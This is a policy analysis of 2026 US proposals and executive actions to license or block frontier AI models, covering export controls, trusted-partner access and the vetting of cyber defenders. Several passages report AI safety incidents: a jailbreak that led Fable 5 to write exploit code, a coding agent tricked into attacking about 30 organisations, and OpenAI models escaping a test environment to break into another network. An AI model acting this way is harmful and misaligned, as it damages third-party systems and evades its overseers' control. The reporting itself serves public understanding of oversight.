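Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July, and Trahan has since revised it. The act contains a detailed procedure for emergencies. The July version did not create a release licence, but it let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defined this as a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident had to involve a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or other serious crime, or a model escaping control.

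Heron's training took about 10^25 operations, too few for that bill's threshold of 10^26. Suppose its developer trains a larger successor, Heron 2, and the government learns that criminals are about to use it against hospitals. The case would run as follows:

- **Day 0:** The Secretary serves a provisional order. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close.
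- **Day 10:** The company's time to request a hearing runs out.
- **Day 40:** The Secretary must have decided the case, because the bill allows 30 days from the request.
- **Day 45:** The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order and must give the company the information behind it. However, the hearing officer may be someone the Secretary has chosen. Except on constitutional claims, no court can review the provisional order until there is a final one, so Heron 2 could be off the market for more than six weeks before an independent judge considered the evidence. In court, the company must show that the final order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. The suspension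 continues during the case unless the judge lifts it.

The July bill backs these orders with fines of up to $10 million a day and prison terms of up to ten years for wilful violations. An order also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts with them. It would not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the model and acted alone.

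The emergency procedure differs most clearly from a licence when test results are ambiguous. Heron 2 stays on sale under the emergency procedure because the government cannot prove an imminent danger, whereas a licensing law would prevent its release because the company cannot prove that it is safe.

### The proposals of December 2026

Several proposals were under discussion in early December 2026, but none was law. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, whereas the July version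 of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden many state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting.

The other two proposals come from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress. Politico obtained the draft, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Amodei then outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The table also includes the July FRONTIER Act, because its text sets out its rules on proof and appeal in full. A dash marks a term that the accounts named here do not report.

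| Proposal | Trigger | Tester | Blocking power | Standard of proof | Appeal | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verifiers | No release without approval | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Independent verifiers | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Training compute above 10^26 operations; heavier duties for larger developers | Licensed private verifiers, for the largest developers | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary | Adequate evidence of imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then federal court | No delay stated for emergency orders; main developer duties after a year or more |
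| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary can block release | Government safety standards; serious and immediate danger for emergency action | – | Emergency orders almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation of frontier developers and their models | Private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government can block release or use | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Government must first persuade a court | – |
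| Amodei's outline | Frontier developers | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Government can block risky training | – | – | – |

The MONITOR Act is the only proposal that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act comes close, because it would require models to meet government standards, including models that a company uses only internally. Jacobs sets out the standard for the Act's emergency power in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three congressional bills, but see the 18-month wait as its biggest problem. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold each year, it will fall about fifteenfold during that wait.

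Anthropic's draft places the heaviest burden on the government. To block a model, the government would have to show in court that it poses an imminent risk of a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. But nobody has used the model before its release, so the government may be unable to show that an attack is imminent even if it has a strong capability test. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The court requirement would, however, stop an official from removing a product on mere suspicion. Anthropic defended the draft as a set of sensible policies. It also said it would rewrite a provision overriding some state laws, as The Next Web reported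 in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

### China's filing requirement

China already has an approval system for many AI services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public to carry out a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before they launch a service to the public.

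The provider has to supply the evidence. TC260-003, a technical document that a Chinese standards committee issued in February 2024, set numerical pass marks. A model had to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer. Providers could run the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it. By the regulator's count, 302 services had completed the filing by the end of 2024.

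China's experience shows that a regulator can process hundreds of applications, but it is weaker evidence that one could license models based on their dangerous capabilities at the same pace, because the Chinese tests mainly concern what a model says. The first category of risk in TC260-003 is content that violates "core socialist values". An official can use a list of questions to test whether a model refuses, but a realistic test of hacking ability can take months to build. The Chinese measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so a developer could use a dangerous model internally without filing anything.

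### What the US Constitution allows

An American licensing law would face court challenges that China's rules do not, the first of them over the agency's authority. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing regime would need new legislation, though existing emergency powers might allow some restrictions in a true emergency.

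Congress went fairly quickly from a 269-page discussion draft to the July FRONTIER Act, taking seven weeks according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. But introducing a bill is easier than passing it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July version as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The second challenge concerns free speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its trained weights. It probably also protects text that people write with a model, although the model has no speech rights.

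The closest precedent is a 1990s case about encryption. Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a government licence before he could share his encryption program, Snuffle, abroad. In 1996 a federal district court agreed that his source code was speech. The appeals court later excluded object code, the form of a program that a machine runs and people do not normally read, from its ruling. Weights resemble object code in this respect, which supports Mark and Scher's view. But the case left no binding precedent, and a researcher could argue that publishing weights communicates a scientific result.

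If releasing a model did count as speech, requiring a licence would be a prior restraint, a rule that restricts speech before it happens. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A ban on publishing particular research would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. To justify one, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A release licence would be an administrative prior restraint, which courts are likely to allow if the procedure protects the applicant well enough.

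Those protections could defeat much of the purpose of licensing. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt court review, and placed the burden of proof on the censor. If judges treated weights as speech and applied that test in full, the regulator would have to prove that Heron was dangerous, and the licence would work much like an emergency order. Whether a licensing law could keep the burden on developers therefore depends heavily on Mark and Scher's judgement about weights.

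Mark and Scher see little risk from the constitutional right to due process, but advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. A company that already holds a licence generally has a stronger claim to a hearing than an applicant. Mark and Scher worry more about speed, because federal agencies normally publish a draft rule and consider public comments before it takes effect. The July FRONTIER Act kept this procedure and gave the regulator 180 days to write the main rules, during which developers could release several new models.

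### Does licensing protect incumbents?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that an industry controls the agency meant to regulate it. Critics of licensing also use it for rules that only established companies can afford to follow.

The simplest part of the objection is that fixed costs take a larger share of a smaller developer's budget. Suppose that applications, tests and extra security cost $20 million a year. That would be 5 percent of the $400 million that Heron's developer spends on research each year, but only 0.5 percent for a company that spends $4 billion.

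Legislators can reduce this disadvantage by setting thresholds that exempt small companies. The July FRONTIER Act required licensed verifiers only for developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Representative Scott Franklin describes the targets as a "handful of companies" in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Heron 2's developer spent $1.2 billion over three years, so it would not need a licensed verifier. If its revenue over that period exceeded $50 million, it would still have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.

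Such thresholds also exempt any dangerous models that small companies build. The July bill partly avoided this problem because its emergency orders applied to frontier developers of any size, so the government could stop a small company's model even if the company was exempt from most of the paperwork. However, the regulator could only raise the compute threshold. Since developers need less compute every year to reach the same capability, increasingly capable models would have fallen outside even the emergency orders.

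Delay also burdens newcomers. A company with one product earns nothing from it while waiting for a licence, but a larger competitor can keep selling its licensed models. A deadline helps only if the law also specifies what happens when the regulator misses it. Automatic approval would release untested models, and automatic refusal would leave the applicant no better off. More staff for the regulator would help both safety and competition, so the Institute for Security and Technology's point about capacity applies here too.

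Capture is harder to assess, because it can produce rules that are too strict for newcomers or too weak for everyone. Anthropic's draft looks more like the second kind. Hashim thinks the company's business interests won out over its safety concerns, but a bill that makes models harder to block would do little to keep out competitors. Amodei's outline is more demanding. It includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That would slow whichever company was ahead, so it would be unlikely to protect its lead. Sacks's charge is more persuasive about the compulsory assessments and outside testing, since these add fixed costs that large companies can bear most easily.

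The proposals would also put burdens on large AI companies, which suggests that those companies are not simply writing their own rules. Schiff welcomed the largest companies' calls for regulation in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), but wanted a law to make independent monitors compulsory for every company. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, and a rich company has more to lose from such lawsuits than a start-up. Parts of the industry also objected to an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice said that the bill's audits could put trade secrets at risk.

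Supporters of the FRONTIER Act hope that independent testers will guard against capture. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, called for a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes. But if there are only about five large developers, a verifier would have a strong financial reason to keep each one as a customer. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but evaluators would still want to be hired again.

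The July FRONTIER Act addressed this with rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly review of the verifiers' independence by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The bill also required the regulator to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But it shielded verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except for wilful misconduct. Their accountability would therefore have depended mostly on the regulator's willingness to revoke licences, and a regulator influenced by the industry would be the least likely to revoke them.

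## How the United States came to control model releases without a licensing law in 2026

The executive branch began deciding who could use new AI models months before the December bills. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary review and included an express statement that it did not create a licence. By the end of the month his administration had forced one company to withdraw its newest models and persuaded another to hold back its own.

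### The order of 2 June

In May, the White House abandoned a draft executive order that would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The signed version, Executive Order 14409, makes testing voluntary and limits it to 30 days. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* cites press reports that the shorter period was critical to winning over the industry.

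Section 3(b), as printed in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to design the review together with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model, which depends on the classified cyber benchmark. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also choose trusted partners, which are organisations that receive the model before the public does, or instead of the public. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

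The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not when it releases it to the public. Just Security points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have early access. The government and a willing developer could therefore restrict a model to a small group indefinitely.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This restricts only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that departments already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

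### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Anthropic says the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws in it. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to the government.

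At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get an export licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Within hours of receiving the letter, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

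The order was aimed at foreigners, but it also affected Americans because Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign. Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so a user's location does not show whether they are one. A hospital in Ohio might employ a Canadian programmer on a temporary visa, and she might share an account with American colleagues. A payment card and a network address would not reveal her nationality. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic had no time to build the nationality checks that a company might use for a small group of approved users. Since any answer might go to a foreign person without a licence, the only sure way to comply was to stop answering all users.

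Customers who used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic as the supplier. The technical explanation is enough to account for the complete shutdown, although, as Reddie remarks, the shutdown may also have served a political purpose.

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. This sequence makes sense if officials cared mainly about who the users were, since they could check a list of organisations but not the general public.

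Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that it trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, report significant jailbreaks quickly and supply computing power for government tests. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

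### A request to OpenAI

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which describes this as the government's first such request before a release. OpenAI did not receive an export order. On 26 June, the same day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies.

Accounts differ on how much the government controlled the list of partners. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But Quartz (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI employees that officials were approving access customer by customer. OpenAI added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others. The company had agreed to it because it thought this was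 the fastest route to a broad release.

CAISI then examined the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release on 8 July. OpenAI released it the next day. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talks with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). He also called the government's technical abilities impressive.

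The government still had a role in choosing users after both models were publicly available. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was now deciding who could join Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026).

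### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. They finished at the start of August, but the White House decided not to publish the framework. The order makes the cyber benchmark classified, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official argued the government need not share a document widely merely because it is unclassified.

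Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended White House briefings on 4 August. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, regardless of their hacking ability. During the 30-day review, a developer would have to limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Various officials, rather than a single office, would take part in the review.

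The companies at the briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Much of the rest of the industry did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. In September a coalition of groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. The administration had still not published the framework on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns whether developers could share covered models with foreign governments.

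In early December, the MONITOR Act is still before Congress. A developer with a powerful new closed model faces a voluntary review under rules the public has not seen, and knows that the Commerce Department has already used an export order to take a model off the market.

### Is using a model an export?

Export controls usually apply when something such as a machine, a blueprint or software leaves the country. They also cover a "deemed export", which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer in the United States may need a licence to show a restricted chip design to a visiting colleague from abroad.

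Someone who uses Fable 5 receives much less than that colleague. The user types a request and gets an answer from a model running on computers that Anthropic controls, but never sees the model's weights (its trained parameters), design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore argues that it is a considerable stretch to call this exchange a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department's export bureau explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

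In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, evidently because it saw a gap in them. The bill had not become law when Commerce wrote to Anthropic.

One of Commerce's two possible replies is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Access would then be a slow way of transferring the technology. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to object code, which the deemed-export rule explicitly leaves out even though a programmer can, with enough effort, partly reconstruct source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chat with a model one.

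The other reply is that some of a model's answers may count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that this definition arguably covers outputs such as information that would help an adversary carry out a cyberattack. This reply fits the regulations better, because the user does receive the output. But it would support a rule about dangerous answers more easily than a ban on the whole model, and the letter to Anthropic named the models. To justify the wider ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop the dangerous answers.

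The letter's stated legal grounds are another problem. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied the licence requirement to foreigners of every nationality. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Commerce also cited a broader law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. That law helps explain why Commerce might control a new kind of technology, but not why using the technology remotely should count as exporting it.

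Commerce's authority is clearest over the weights, which are the technology itself. Anthropic's foreign employees may have direct access to the weights, so a deemed-export rule could apply to them. Rozenshtein warns that such a rule might lock out some of the researchers who were needed to fix the jailbreak.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a more conventional control, the AI Diffusion Rule, which added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the export control list. The rule also sorted countries into three tiers, with preferential access for 18 close allies. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect. The withdrawal removed the threshold and the allies' preferential terms but left the underlying export laws in place. Commerce could still act in 2026, but it had no listed category for a model like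 Fable 5 and no published test for which models to restrict.

Keeping the rule would not have settled the argument about Fable 5, because the rule covered model weights, which ordinary users never receive. Kaplan's figures also suggest that some frontier models would have fallen below its compute threshold. Mayer Brown points to another option, a temporary category for new technologies on the control list. By publishing a control there, Commerce would tell every developer which capabilities require a licence, whereas a letter informs only the company that receives it.

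Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond what the law allows. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left a judge little to decide. The government's legal theory could therefore remain untested until the government uses it again.

### The security case

Rozenshtein summarises the administration's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. By that account, a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious jailbreak, which Sacks described as making a cyber weapon operable. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable 5, and they turned to export controls only after the company refused.

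The general danger was real. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In July 2026, after the Fable dispute, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's network. A government that could act only after months of rule-making would have little chance of stopping an attack in progress.

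It is less clear that this particular jailbreak justified a shutdown. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of the exploit. If that result holds, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The government has published no evidence against it. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

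Officials could reply that a minor jailbreak may be an early sign of a worse one. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of a model's hacking abilities. But the same is probably true of every developer's models. Anthropic therefore argued that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would halt almost all new releases. To make its strongest case, the government would need either evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous or a rule that also covered its competitors, but it had made neither public.

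### De facto licensing and its critics

Critics say that these events add up to de facto licensing. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that together they did, because the government decided which standards a model must meet, who got it early and when the public could have it. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted its "voluntary" limits two weeks after seeing what could happen to a company that refused.

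The label fits some of these events better than others. The order to Anthropic was a formal licence requirement, though under a law written for exports. OpenAI's case is closer to de facto licensing in the strict sense, because the company received only a request but waited for clearance before its broad release. The White House can fairly reply that OpenAI was legally free to refuse. The system is also narrower than the licensing regimes in the previous section, because it leaves out open models and, according to Axios, probably many companies with less advanced systems. For the few developers at the frontier, though, refusing a request could lead to a formal order like the one Anthropic received.

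Dean Ball, who had earlier proposed regulating AI companies rather than individual models, reached the same conclusion as Conner despite their different politics. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the arrangement "de facto involuntary licensing" and complained that nobody, not even the administration, knew what the requirements were. He published this criticism before moving to OpenAI, one of the companies subject to the arrangement.

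Members of Congress also wanted to know the rules. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans asked Commerce for its legal authority, its technical evidence and its criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Representative Liccardo's office. Five senators followed on 3 August with a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026). They accepted that the administration might have had real security concerns, but objected that the process was opaque and unpredictable. Their nine questions included how a company could present technical evidence or appeal, and how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked what authority officials had to demand changes to a model while raising the possibility of export controls.

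The lack of an appeal matters most when the government relies on informal pressure. Anthropic had a letter that a court could examine, whereas the "many changes" that OpenAI's Altman mentioned came out of private talks. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the government has no standard process for judging a model's risks and no proportionate response once it finds a problem. Requiring a fix by a deadline, or restricting only the hacking functions, would have done less damage than a worldwide shutdown.

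Critics also fear favouritism. Conner describes three hypothetical cases. The administration could secretly give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but not to its Democratic counterpart. It could block one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. It could also demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release.

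The record is more ambiguous. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the export controls. A federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, while an appeals court upheld another under a different law, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

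The government also held back OpenAI's model and restored Fable 5 in less than three weeks, which suggests that it was not simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. If Sacks's account is accurate, Anthropic may have received harsher treatment because it refused a request that OpenAI later accepted. But with the criteria and the list of partners secret, outsiders would struggle to tell favouritism from a sound security decision, and even an honest official would find it hard to disprove favouritism.

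Secrecy already gives an advantage to the companies invited to the August briefings, which know what the framework contains while their smaller competitors have to guess. Just Security notes that the law firm A&O Shearman advised companies to approach agencies "proactively" to improve their chances of becoming trusted partners. The advice is reasonable, but it favours companies that can afford lobbyists in Washington.

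### Allies without a guarantee

The June order cut off America's allies along with its adversaries. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost both models without warning and had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. At first, only approved American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for its international partners.

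Leicht predicted something like this in *Cut Off* in May. He expected the US government to see new models first, followed by trusted American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones. He also feared that the government would eventually use access as a bargaining chip in unrelated disputes, such as trade talks. The events of June fit the first prediction better than the second. The government restricted foreign access and favoured domestic partners, but over a security concern, and the public record does not show it demanding trade concessions in return for access.

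Most allies cannot easily build their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Britain has strong AI researchers and a respected testing institute, but its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

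Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo, China develop BeiDou and Russia restore its older GLONASS system, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that even friendly countries will duplicate a vital capability if one state can withdraw it, because no assurance that it won't is ever fully credible.

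The comparison with navigation satellites explains why allies would want their own models, but it is weaker evidence that they could have them. A navigation satellite provides much the same service for years, while a frontier model soon falls behind. The paper cites an estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020. It therefore recommends cheaper protection, such as using at least two suppliers and storing an open-weight model on domestic computers in case those suppliers fail.

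They also want allies to negotiate guaranteed access. The United States would publish its criteria for restrictions, consult allies in advance and exempt them where possible. Developers would set up schemes that preserve access for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders when the general public loses it. In June, such a scheme could have let a British hospital's security team keep its access while Commerce investigated the jailbreak.

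A guarantee would have the same problem as GPS, since the country that gives it can also break it. Leicht suggests that allies offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in exchange for contracts that guarantee access to frontier models. The companies would lose that energy if access stopped, so they would have a strong reason to lobby Washington on their customers' behalf. This would help countries with spare energy more than others, and the US government might still accept the loss if it saw a serious threat. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that June 2026 is a single case and may be an aberration, but they expect governments to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. When the White House briefed companies in August, it was still unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

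## How users are approved for restricted models

The government has not explained how an organisation becomes a trusted partner. Anthropic and OpenAI have described more of their own procedures, which cover users from the largest technology companies to individual researchers.

Approving someone for a restricted model takes more than a test of competence. An older idea is to license individual AI users as governments license drivers, giving a licence to anyone who passes a test and revoking it for serious misconduct. But a test of skill could approve a skilled hacker who should be kept out. A driving licence also covers all public roads, while a security tester needs the owner's permission for each system.

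### The approval chain

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example wants its security team to use Heron to find flaws. Heron's developer must first establish who is applying. OpenAI, for example, requires individual applicants to be at least 18 and considers the results of identity checks. A company may instead complete one intake process for the whole organisation.

The developer then vets the organisation. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, suggests doing this through know-your-customer checks. The developer would confirm the hospital's legal status, assess its security practices and check the backgrounds of the staff who will use the model.

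The hospital also has to state its purpose. OpenAI asks applicants which defensive work they want to do and limits that work to systems and data they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Under this rule, the hospital could test its own booking server but would need permission to test its software supplier's network. The developer can't tell from a prompt who owns a server, so it depends partly on the applicant's word.

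A thief who took over one of the hospital's accounts would get the same reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) therefore announced that from 1 September individual users would need hardware security keys, small devices they must have with them to log in. For the riskiest models, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests allowing access only from secured terminals in controlled facilities.

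Next the developer chooses a level of access. If the hospital only wants to review its own code, it doesn't need a version of Heron that will attack a running server.

*Asymmetry by Design* suggests rechecking approved users periodically, or ending their access once they finish a particular job, such as patching the zero-day vulnerabilities in one program. A periodic check would catch a former hospital employee who had kept their account. The developer can also remove a user whose logged activity looks like misuse.

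### Matching the model to the defender

In the framework proposed in *Asymmetry by Design*, the developer first rates the model's hacking skill on a scale from Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). The developer scores each area of hacking separately and uses the highest score, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. The framework then offers three approaches, which become stricter as the score rises.

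Promote Access is for models of modest ability. The developer makes the model widely available and may offer defenders early access, technical help or financial incentives. Attackers can also use the model without close oversight.

Under Manage Access, the developer gives different users different levels of capability. In the framework's sample tiers, a major operating-system maker could automate even clearly malicious operations to test its defences. A smaller security firm could write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else would get a version with safeguards against such dual-use work. Administering the tiers takes time and may delay legitimate defenders.

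Under Deny by Default, only a select few can use a model or, in the extreme case, only its developer and governments. It is meant for models that could, for instance, give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. Its main drawback, in the framework's terms, is an "offensive overhang". If an attacker steals the model or builds an equally good one, most defenders will never have worked with anything like it.

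The framework then rates defenders on maturity and criticality. Maturity is how well an organisation protects itself and how readily it can adopt AI tools. Criticality is how much the wider digital world, or an essential service, depends on it. Organisations that score high on both, such as Apple, Cisco and national cyber agencies, are "keystone defenders". Many power and water companies are "low-maturity critical actors" because they provide essential services but have old equipment and few AI specialists. "Force multipliers", such as independent researchers and universities, are less critical but can find flaws in software that many others use. They would be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities increased sharply, because they are numerous and hard to oversee.

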